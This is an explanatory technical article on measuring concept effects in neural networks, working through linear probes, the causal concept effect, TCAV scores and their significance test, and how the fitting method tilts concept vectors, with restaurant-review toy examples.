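# TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP: three linear ways to measure what a concept does in a neural network

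## What is a concept effect inside a neural network?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning research that describes what a neural network does in terms people already use, such as "striped" or "good food", rather than in terms of single pixels or words. For example, the owner of a program that predicts star ratings from the text of restaurant reviews may want to know how much the quality of the food matters to the prediction, compared with the service or the noise. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and iterative nullspace projection (INLP) each produce a number for such a question. All three represent the concept as one or more directions in the space of numbers that the network computes between the text and the predicted rating, but they measure different things about those directions. None of these measurements is by definition "the effect of the food", so the effect needs a definition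 that does not depend on any of the methods.

### The representation, the head and the probe

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Choosing a layer cuts the network in two. The part up to that layer, written $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h = \phi(x)$, the representation. The part after it, the head, written $g$, turns $h$ into the output. The whole model is then

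$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)) = g(h).$$

In the review classifier, $x$ is the text, $h$ may contain several hundred numbers, and the output is a predicted rating. The classifier actually outputs a probability for each of the five ratings, but we use a single number to simplify the arithmetic. We can split the network into two separate parts at $h$ only if everything that influences the output passes through $h$. Many studies take $h$ from a single word or image patch, so information can also reach the output through neighbouring positions.

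A list of numbers is a vector, and it helps to picture it as a point in space. Suppose, unrealistically, that $h$ has just two coordinates, $h = (F, S)$, where $F$ is $+1$ when the review praises the food and $-1$ when it criticises it, and $S$ does the same for the service. A review with a fine meal and a rude waiter has $h = (1, -1)$. A direction is an arrow $v$ in the same space, usually of length 1. The inner product of $h$ and $v$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results,

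$$h \cdot v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2,$$

and it measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. Along the food direction $(1, 0)$ the review scores $1$. Along the mixed direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ it scores $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$.

A trained network has no coordinate labelled "food", so a researcher has to find the direction from data. A linear probe does this with a classifier that predicts "good food" whenever $w \cdot h + b > 0$. The researcher collects reviews with known food quality, runs each one through $\phi$ without altering the network, and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The vector $w$ then serves as a concept direction. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the general setup, in which one model maps inputs to outputs and a second classifier, trained separately on its own dataset, maps the first model's representations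 to some property. In his example, the first model classifies sentiment, and the probe predicts parts of speech from its representations.

It is hard to tell whether a probe's accuracy is high or low without a baseline, which Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8. One baseline is a constant guess. Another is a probe of a network with random weights, since a probe can recover a good deal even from random representations. A third is John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control task, in which the labels are random and the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

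Using a single $w$ assumes the "linear representation hypothesis". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this as the view that concepts form linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts) in a model's representations.

### Readable does not mean used

Suppose a probe predicts food quality from $h$ with 95% accuracy. This supports the claim that $h$ carries food quality in a readable form. It does not show that the head responds to the food direction, or that the predicted rating would change if the meal had been better or worse.

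In the two-coordinate model with the head $g(h) = 3 + S$, a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ recovers food quality perfectly, but the rating does not depend on $F$. A review gets 4 stars for good service and 2 for bad, regardless of the food. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses a similar construction, a small network that takes three integers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three internal values. One of these equals $i + j$ and another equals $k$, so a probe that copies them out is never wrong. The output weights on the three values are 0, 1 and 0, and the two that the probe copies both have weight 0, so they do not affect the output.

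Training does not always remove information that a network has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so that tense could not help a model choose the answer. They then trained a probe to read tense from the resulting sentence vectors, on a separate set of sentences where always guessing the same tense scores 50%. For their simplest model the probe scored 82.2%, against 82.4% for the same model trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With ordinary training data, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered the probe's score on the simplest model from 83.7% to 60.1%.

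The probe in this experiment had a hidden layer, so it was not strictly linear. The result shows that the training task did not need tense, but it does not show that the finished head does not respond to tense. Showing that requires changing $h$ inside the network.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a linear probe can read from a vision transformer with what affects its output. A vision transformer is an image network that keeps one vector for each patch of the picture. They trained it to count black shapes, from 1 to 10, and then copied patch vectors from the processing of one image into the processing of another. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch that contains a shape reads the total count with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's vector does not change the predicted count. In the middle layers, the probe does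 poorly on the same patches, but copying a shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changes the prediction from 1 to 2. So a low probe score does not show that a part of the network has no effect on the output. The images are synthetic, and each vector belongs to a single patch, so information has many ways around it. This makes the mismatch less surprising than it would be if the intervention blocked them all.

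The evidence from language models is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B and split the model's representation into thousands of learned directions. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This is a preprint about one probe in one model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

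Reviews of the field treat the point as settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

### Used does not mean effective in the world

The gap between the head's response and the effect of the food itself gets less attention, but it matters more for the three methods. With the same head, $g(h) = 3 + S$, suppose that food and service are either both good or both bad in every review used to train the probe. Because such data doesn't favour either coordinate, a standard classifier gives both equal weight: $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The researcher labels this direction "food quality", and it separates good food from bad without error on reviews of that kind. Moving $h$ by one unit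 along $v$ raises the rating by 0.71 stars, but only because half of $v$ is service. If we rewrite a review so that the lobster is terrible and the waiter stays polite, only $F$ changes, and the rating stays the same.

The reverse inference is safer. If changing the food changes the rating, and everything passes through $h$, then the change must have moved $h$ and the head must respond to that movement. But $h$ may not have moved along the direction that the probe found.

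### The causal concept effect

The standard definition of the effect makes no reference to $h$ at all. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from a classifier that recognises bicycles in street photographs. Cars and bicycles often appear together in its training images, with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to do without the cars: edit them out, and its output for "bicycle" stays virtually the same. Many explanation methods would still name "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle". The authors want a quantity that is zero here, and they define it with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Writing $do(C = c)$ means setting the concept $C$ to the value $c$ by an intervention, where ordinary conditioning would merely select the cases in which $C$ happens to equal $c$. Let $m(c)$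 be the model's average output when an intervention gives the concept the value $c$ in every input,

$$m(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. In general form, the causal concept effect of changing $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is the difference between two such averages:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = m(c') - m(c).$$

Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome.

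An average can hide a lot. Bad food might sink a review that is otherwise glowing and make no difference to one that is already furious. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, therefore define an individual version for a single review $x_u$, where $u$ stands for the state of affairs behind it, that is, this diner and this evening:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_u, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c',\, U = u)\right] - f(x_u).$$

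The average remains in the first term because the same evening with different food could have led to more than one text. In practice there is usually one such text, and the estimate becomes a subtraction,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f = f(x_u^{c'}) - f(x_u^{c}).$$

The two texts form a counterfactual pair. Averaging the subtraction over many pairs gives an estimate of CaCE.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate such pairs with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has an overall rating of 4. The rating falls to 2 if the lobster is terrible and to 3 if the review doesn't mention it. These are toy ratings of the texts; the effect on a classifier is the difference between its outputs for the two texts. The effect of a concept therefore depends on which two values are compared, and changing good food to bad food is a different change from removing any mention of food.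 A method that deletes a concept can imitate only the removal.

The formulas don't specify what stays fixed. Goyal and colleagues assume that a single concept can change while all the others stay the same, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude each other. The assumption also gives an odd answer when one concept causes another. If poor food makes a diner feel overcharged, a diner reviewing the same evening with worse food would probably complain about the price too. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) include such consequences by specifying a causal model of how the concepts in a text depend on one another. They change one concept, pass the change on to everything it causes, hold the remaining random influences fixed, and have a language model write the new text. On this reading, CaCE is the change in output when the concept changes and everything it does not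 cause stays the same.

The second half of each pair is hard to obtain. Goyal and colleagues ask how the concept "male" affects a classifier that detects doctors in photographs. The ideal test would replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. They approximate such edits with a generative model trained on the classifier's own data, and concede that this model may itself learn correlations from the data, such as cars appearing next to bicycles. In CEBaB, paid workers rewrote the reviews by hand. Toker and colleagues object that a human edit only approximates the review the diner would have written. Their own pairs follow exactly from a causal model, but they had to specify that model themselves, and the texts are synthetic.

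### Why a plain comparison goes wrong

Counterfactual pairs take a lot of work to produce. An easier method is to take the model's average output over reviews that praise the food and subtract its average output over reviews that criticise the food.

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid C = c'\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid C = c\right]$$

This looks almost like CaCE, but it has no $do$, so the reviews in the two groups differ in food and in whatever tends to accompany food. Suppose that food and service agree in 80% of reviews, and that we compare a head that uses only service with one that uses both.

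| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Rating if $g = 3 + S$ | Rating if $g = 3 + F + S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40% | 4 | 5 |
| good | bad | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| bad | good | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| bad | bad | 40% | 2 | 1 |

With the service-only head, reviews with good food average 3.6 stars and reviews with bad food average 2.4, a difference of 1.2 stars, although the true effect of food is zero. With the head that uses both food and service, the averages are 4.6 and 1.4, a difference of 3.2 stars, although the true effect is 2. Both differences are 1.2 stars too high because food is correlated with service, which is good in 80% of the reviews with good food and only 20% of the others. If good food had tended to come with bad service, the differences would have been too low.

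Goyal and colleagues produced this situation by training a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using single-bar images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction when they changed only the colour, so the CaCE of colour was zero. If both orientations are equally common and the network makes no mistakes, its average prediction still differs by 0.8 between green and red images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

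Comparing only reviews with the same service quality would correct the table. Among reviews with good service, the service-only head gives 4 stars whether the food is good or bad. This method works only if someone has labelled every concept that is correlated with food quality, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could do such labelling for natural images.

### Three questions about a direction

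TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive the output is to a very small step in $h$ along the concept direction. ConceptSHAP measures what share of the model's accuracy each concept in a set accounts for. INLP removes from $h$ the information about the concept that linear probes can recover, then measures how the output changes.

Abraham and colleagues classify TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP as methods that don't control for correlated concepts. Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of 1.0 for colour on the coloured bars, even though colour had zero effect there. They suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused the high score.

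## How does TCAV build a concept vector, and what does its score measure?

A TCAV score runs from 0 to 1. On the coloured bars described above, colour scored 1.0 although recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, and the steps of the method show how that can happen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed TCAV to let people test a concept of their own on a trained classifier, for example whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra". The method does not retrain or alter the network, and the concept need not be one of the classes the network learned. It gives one score for a whole class, such as all zebra photographs, whereas many other methods explain a single picture.

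### From examples to a vector

The user defines the concept by collecting examples. For "striped", these might be photographs of striped fabric, walls and animals, which form the concept set $P$. A second set $N$ contains random photographs. The sets can be small. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for Captum, an open-source explanation library, uses 120 images for each concept and each random set.

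The user runs both sets of images through the network up to the chosen layer and keeps the representation $h = \phi(x)$ of each image. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of image network at the time, a layer produces a grid of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels. TCAV flattens this grid into one long vector.

The user then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets, making $w \cdot h + b$ positive for as many images in $P$ and negative for as many in $N$ as possible. The original code fits a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). It also offers logistic regression, which models the probability that $h$ comes from the concept set as $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical accuracy of these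 probes as 80 to 95%.

The points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form the boundary between the two sets. For any two points on the boundary, the difference between them has an inner product of zero with $w$, so $w$ stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the concept examples. Scaling it to length 1 gives the concept activation vector, or CAV:

$$v_C = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

TCAV does not use the constant $b$ again. Suppose the classifier for "good food" in the two-coordinate restaurant model returns $w = (4, 3)$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$, and dividing $w$ by 5 gives the CAV $(0.8, 0.6)$. The second coordinate is not zero because, in this example, reviews that praise the food also tend to praise the service.

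Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by using them to rank pictures that weren't in the training examples. They ranked each picture by its cosine similarity to the CAV, which is the inner product of $h$ and $v_C$ divided by the length of $h$. When they trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, which they connect to suits and ties. They read this both as a sign that the vector matches its concept and as evidence that ranking can expose biases in the examples. Both readings seem fair, and the second is a warning, because the vector labelled "CEO" had picked up clothing.

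The TCAV paper also used the classifiers' accuracy as a rough guide to where a network learns a concept. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later ones.

### One derivative by hand

The CAV comes from the probe alone. The head enters at the next step, through the logit of a class $k$, written $g_k(h)$: the raw score that the network computes for the class before it converts all such scores into probabilities. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$, for an input $x$ with representation $h$, as a directional derivative:

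$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h + \epsilon v_C) - g_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h) \cdot v_C.$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k(h)$ lists how fast the logit changes along each coordinate of $h$. Its inner product with the CAV is the logit's rate of change along the concept direction.

Take the restaurant model again, and let the logit for "five stars" be

$$g_5(F, S) = 2F + S + FS.$$

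The last term makes good food count for more when the service is good as well. The rate of change is $2 + S$ along the food coordinate and $1 + F$ along the service coordinate. For the review with a fine meal and a rude waiter, $h = (1, -1)$, so the gradient is $(1, 2)$ and the sensitivity is

$$S = (1, 2) \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0.$$

A small step of $\epsilon = 0.01$ confirms this. It moves the representation to $(1.008, -0.994)$ and raises the logit from 0 to about 0.02, which is 2.0 per unit. For a review with good food and good service, the gradient is $(3, 2)$ and the sensitivity is 3.6.

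Of the 2.0 for the first review, 1.2 comes from the service coordinate, even though the vector is labeled "good food", and the final number doesn't separate the two parts. The derivative describes how the head responds right next to a real representation, where there may be no real inputs. In this model, no review produces the point that the step reaches, since $F$ is always $+1$ or $-1$ in the data. A positive derivative also doesn't guarantee that five stars become more probable, because it only measures the change in the five-star logit, and the same step may raise the four-star logit by more.

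A derivative also treats the head as linear around $h$. Where the output has saturated, for instance, the derivative can be close to zero even though a larger change in the concept would change the output. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes a different sensitivity score that accounts for the nonlinearity of the later layers.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a large effect

The TCAV score is the share of inputs in a class with a positive sensitivity. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs that carry the label $k$, then

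$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}.$$

Each input counts equally toward the TCAV score, whatever the size of its derivative. Suppose a class has ten inputs and a user tests three concepts.

| Concept | Sensitivities on the ten inputs | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | $+2$ on nine, $-0.01$ on one | 0.9 | $1.80$ |
| music | $+0.01$ on nine, $-2$ on one | 0.9 | $-0.19$ |
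| service | $+2$ on six, $-0.01$ on four | 0.6 | $1.20$ |

Food and music have the same score, although the average sensitivity to music is small and negative. Service matters far more than music but scores much lower. A score of 0.9 therefore means that a small step along the vector raises the logit for 90% of the inputs, however small the increase.

If the head is linear, its gradient is the same for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity and the score can only be 0 or 1. For example, with $g(h) = 3 + 0.001F + S$ and a perfect food vector $(1, 0)$, every sensitivity is 0.001 and the score is 1, even though replacing bad food with good food adds only 0.002 stars.

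The same goes for low scores. Wenkmann and Garreau write that a low score indicates a strong negative effect, but the count can support only a consistent one. It cannot even support that much when the sensitivity is exactly zero, because a zero is not positive and the formula counts it together with the negatives. If the head is $g(h) = 3 + S$ and the CAV is exactly $(1, 0)$, the food score is 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the rating every time. With a slight error in the CAV, the sensitivity is no longer zero. A tilt towards good service gives a score of 1, and a tilt the other way gives 0 again. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-TCAV*, single out this jump at zero as a basic flaw of the score. They replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one,

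$$\frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\left(\alpha\, S_{C,k}(x)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of zero now counts as one half, and a large $\alpha$ brings back the original score.

Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the size of the sensitivities, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret across a class. The count also depends only on the sign of each derivative, which does not change with the length of the vector, whereas the raw derivative doubles if the vector is twice as long.

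Captum computes both versions of the score, the count and the average size, for the image classifier GoogLeNet on 50 zebra photographs. Its tutorial averages gradients from several points along a path to each image, whereas Kim and colleagues take one derivative. Two runs use the same striped pictures but different random ones. At one layer, "striped" gets a count of 1.0 in both runs, but the average size is 2.20 in the first and 1.08 in the second. At an earlier layer, the run with the lower count (0.98 against 1.0) has the larger average size.

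To compare TCAV with the effects measured in CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues needed a size, so they replaced the count with the raw derivative. The measured effects are differences between probabilities, but the derivative measures change in logits, so they passed it through tanh, which maps any number into the range from $-1$ to $1$. The benchmark's TCAV results are therefore for this adapted version.

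### The significance test

The classifier returns a vector even if the "concept" examples are random photographs. Where the head is nearly linear, that vector's score will often be close to 0 or 1, so a single high score is weak evidence that the concept matters to the prediction.

Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept examples and a new batch of random examples each time. This gives scores $T_1, \dots, T_n$. If their average is $\bar{T}$ and their standard deviation is $s$, a two-sided t-test compares the average with 0.5:

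$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}.$$

TCAV counts the concept as significant if $t$ is too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance. It also applies a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold when there are several tests. With two tests and the usual 5% level, each p-value has to be below 2.5%.

Random vectors score 0.5 on average, ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero, because when both sets are random, the choice of which one to treat as the concept set is arbitrary. Swapping the sets reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 is as likely as a score of 0.2. An individual random score can still lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

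Other users estimate the baseline. Nicolson and colleagues train CAVs on random images alone, use their mean score at each layer as the null score, and compare the concept's scores with those of the random CAVs. The Captum tutorial runs a two-sample t-test on four striped-against-random classifiers, with a significance threshold of 0.05, and repeats it on classifiers that separate one random set from another. Each test, though, compares the scores for the two classes of the same classifiers. A two-class classifier gives opposite vectors for its classes, so a score of 0.98 for "striped" comes with 0.02 for "random", and the test is in effect another comparison with 0.5.

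The test can remove results that would otherwise look interesting. At one layer of GoogLeNet, some CAVs for "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture. Here the test rules out high scores that came from a chance choice of random images. How much the vectors vary from fit to fit is a separate problem.

A mean TCAV score can be significantly different from 0.5 and still be close to it, because more runs make smaller differences significant. For example, if 500 runs average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.009 and $t$ is 5.6, far beyond any usual threshold.

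### The correlated concept passes the test

All 500 runs reuse the same concept examples. If those examples share something besides the concept, it affects the vector in every run, so the scores can be consistent without isolating the concept. The earlier "food quality" direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, half of which was service, would pass the test this way. If every review in the "good food" set also praises the service, redrawing the random reviews barely changes the vector. With the service-only head, the score is then 1 in every run, although food has no effect on the rating.

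Nicolson and colleagues produced such a case with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. They tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first version of the dataset, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second version, only triangles could be red. "Red" then had a high score too, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar than before. They conclude that the score for "red" is misleading, because the model classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly and so probably does not use the colour.

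That last step is weaker than it looks, because red always indicated a triangle in this dataset. A model could recognise every striped triangle by its shape even if red also raised the logit a little. Recolouring the triangles and recording the change in the model's output would have shown how much the model relied on red. The coloured bars are better evidence because the researchers did change the colour in that test.

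Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to have overlapping CAVs, and they proposed relative CAVs for comparing them. A relative CAV comes from a classifier that separates one concept from one or more others, such as stripes from a mixture of dots and meshes, instead of from random examples. In the restaurant model, a classifier that separates reviews praising only the food from reviews praising only the service might give $(0.71, -0.71)$. With the head $3 + S$, every sensitivity is $-0.71$, and the score of 0 correctly ranks food below service. But $3 + F + 2S$ also gives $-0.71$ everywhere, so the score cannot distinguish a concept with no effect from one with a smaller effect than the other. The comparison also needs examples in which the two concepts occur separately, which correlated data lack.

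### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3, mostly with relative CAVs. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Arms were the most important of the tested concepts for dumbbells, which fits an earlier finding that dumbbell pictures generated from the network included an arm holding the dumbbell. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and the researchers took this and similar results for race as confirmation that the networks were sensitive to gender and race, though they weren't trained on those categories. These results are plausible, but nobody knew the true effects in these networks, and photographs of women can differ from the comparison photographs in many ways besides gender.

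They therefore built a case with an approximate ground truth. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the class name on each image as a caption. At a noise level of 0.3, they replaced 30% of these captions with random words such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured its accuracy on images without captions, which should stay high if the network relied on the picture.

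The TCAV scores used two CAVs per class, one trained on the images and the other on the captions with all other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions and had a high score for the image concept. For cucumbers, some networks depended on the caption, and both the image concept's score and the accuracy without captions rose with the caption noise. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* claims that TCAV closely matches the ground truth.

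The agreement is encouraging, but the only evidence for it is plots for two of the three classes, with no number for how closely the two quantities agree. Accuracy without captions is also an indirect measure, because it can be high even in a network that uses the caption, as long as the picture is enough for the right answer. Swapping the word under a cab and recording the change in the logit would have measured the caption's effect directly. The authors also shuffled the pixels in the caption examples, which removed the cab and made the two concepts much easier to tell apart than food and service are in ordinary reviews.

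The same networks were used to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Fifty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks for one network, covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a 10-point scale, and rated their confidence on a 5-point scale. Workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

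The TCAV paper concludes that saliency maps alone may mislead people, while the TCAV scores for the same cab networks correctly rank the picture first. The first claim follows from the experiment. But the comparison is uneven, because it sets people's reading of saliency maps against the numerical output of TCAV. No group of workers saw TCAV scores, so the study does not test whether people understand them correctly. That would have been worth testing, because people can easily mistake a score of 0.9 for a large effect.

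The last experiment concerns a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on visible signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm abbreviated as HMA had a relatively high score, although doctors treat it as a sign of a more severe grade. The model also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. The paper connects the two findings and suggests that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix a model's errors. The doctor consulted for the experiment said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

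This example shows well how a specialist might use the method, but the evidence is one doctor's opinion, and the connection to the model's errors is loose. The grade 1 score shows that a step along the HMA vector raises the grade 1 logit. Explaining why the model predicts grade 2 for mild cases would require comparing the derivatives of the grade 1 and grade 2 logits on those same images. HMA also appears more often at grade 2, so its vector may contain other signs of a more severe case.

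## How much does a concept vector depend on the way it is fitted?

TCAV takes its vector from the weights of a linear classifier, but there are other ways to turn two sets of labelled representations into a direction, and the choice can reverse a TCAV score. The support vector machine in the original code looks for the widest gap between the two sets, so the examples near the boundary largely determine the weights. Logistic regression takes account of every example, although those far on the correct side hardly matter. The simplest method trains no classifier. It subtracts the average representation of the non-concept examples from that of the concept examples:

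$$d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}.$$

Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which this difference of class means was about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose that some diners gush whether or not the food is good. Let $E$ be $+1$ for a gushing review and $-1$ for a dry one, and let the network compute $h = (F + E, E)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the food quality $F$ exactly, so the best classifier weights for reading it are proportional to $(1, -1)$. But if we rewrite a review to turn a bad meal into a good one without changing the tone, $h$ moves by $(2, 0)$, so the second coordinate stays the same even though the classifier weights it as heavily as the first.

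TCAV needs the direction of change, because the point of its derivative is to show how the output responds when the concept changes. With the head $g(h) = 3 + 0.5h_1 + h_2$, better food adds one star. Along the reading direction, scaled to length 1, the derivative is

$$(0.5, 1) \cdot (0.71, -0.71) \approx -0.35$$

for every review. The TCAV score is 0, as if good food lowered the rating. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$ and gives a score of 1. Food and enthusiasm are unrelated in these reviews, so a classifier's weights can mislead even when there is no correlated concept.

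The problem was known before TCAV. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the same construction for brain recordings, where one channel contains a signal plus the heartbeat and another contains only the heartbeat. People often take a large weight as a sign that a brain region is involved in a task, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. For image networks, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give each concept a decoding direction for finding where it is present in an image and an encoding direction for measuring how the prediction responds to it.

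### How correlated noise tilts the weights

The enthusiasm example has no noise, but the effect does not depend on that. Haufe and Meinecke's main example has two groups of measurements with averages $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups and says nothing about the group on its own. Within each group, the measurements vary with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix},$$

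where the negative entry means that the second coordinate tends to be low when the first is high. For data of this kind the best linear classifier has weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \propto (1, 2),$$

with twice as much weight on the uninformative coordinate. Using the first coordinate alone, the group averages are 3 apart and the noise has a variance of 1.02. Using $h_1 + 2h_2$, they are still 3 apart, but the variance falls to $1.02 - 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42$. The second coordinate cancels noise in the first. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such a feature a suppressor variable, and note that its weight can be arbitrarily large.

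A user who already has the weights can convert them. If $z = w \cdot h$ is the classifier's reading, the direction of change is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

In the example, the covariance is $(2.67, 0)$ and the variance is 2.67, so $s = (1, 0)$, which points along the line through the two averages.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, bring this argument to CAVs. They let the concept move $h$ along $(1, 0)$, and add noise along $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$ as well as a background noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in both coordinates. The weights that keep the noise smallest for a given gap between the groups are then proportional to

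$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the second entry is $-0.83$, and the vector points about 40 degrees away from the concept. They prove that, on average, such a tilt improves the fit of logistic regression and, with enough data, widens the margin of a support vector machine, so more data will not remove the tilt.

The concept vector can also depend on the units of each coordinate. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, unpenalised logistic regression makes its weight ten times smaller, while the direction of change becomes ten times longer in that coordinate. For example, weights $(1, 1)$ and a head with gradient $(2, -1)$ give a derivative of 1 before the vector is scaled to length 1. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the head divides it by 10 again, the network's outputs stay the same, but the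 weights become $(0.1, 1)$, the gradient becomes $(0.2, -1)$ and the derivative becomes $-0.98$. With the difference of means, the vector's first coordinate becomes ten times larger as the gradient's becomes ten times smaller, so this derivative doesn't change. Bringing all coordinates to the same scale before training the classifier also helps, but Pahde and Dreyer write that users commonly skip this step.

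### Does the tilt matter in real networks?

Pahde and colleagues measured the tilt in trained networks using concepts they could add and remove. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as the beak, defines each class. They used the change in $h$ between the versions of an image with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as expected from the theory.

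They also tested TCAV itself on the birds, where the class-defining part is the only valid clue and every score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible with the difference of means, but not with classifier weights. In ResNet-18, every method achieved this. However, the measure ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so 0 counts as just as good as 1.

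A further experiment retrained networks that had learned to rely on the timestamps, penalising their sensitivity along the concept vector. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of an attribution map, which divides the prediction among the pixels, fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the better-aligned vector, the difference of means, and to 0.55 with the support vector machine's vector. In ResNet-18, the share barely changed with either vector, and the difference of means lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 0.84 to 0.76.

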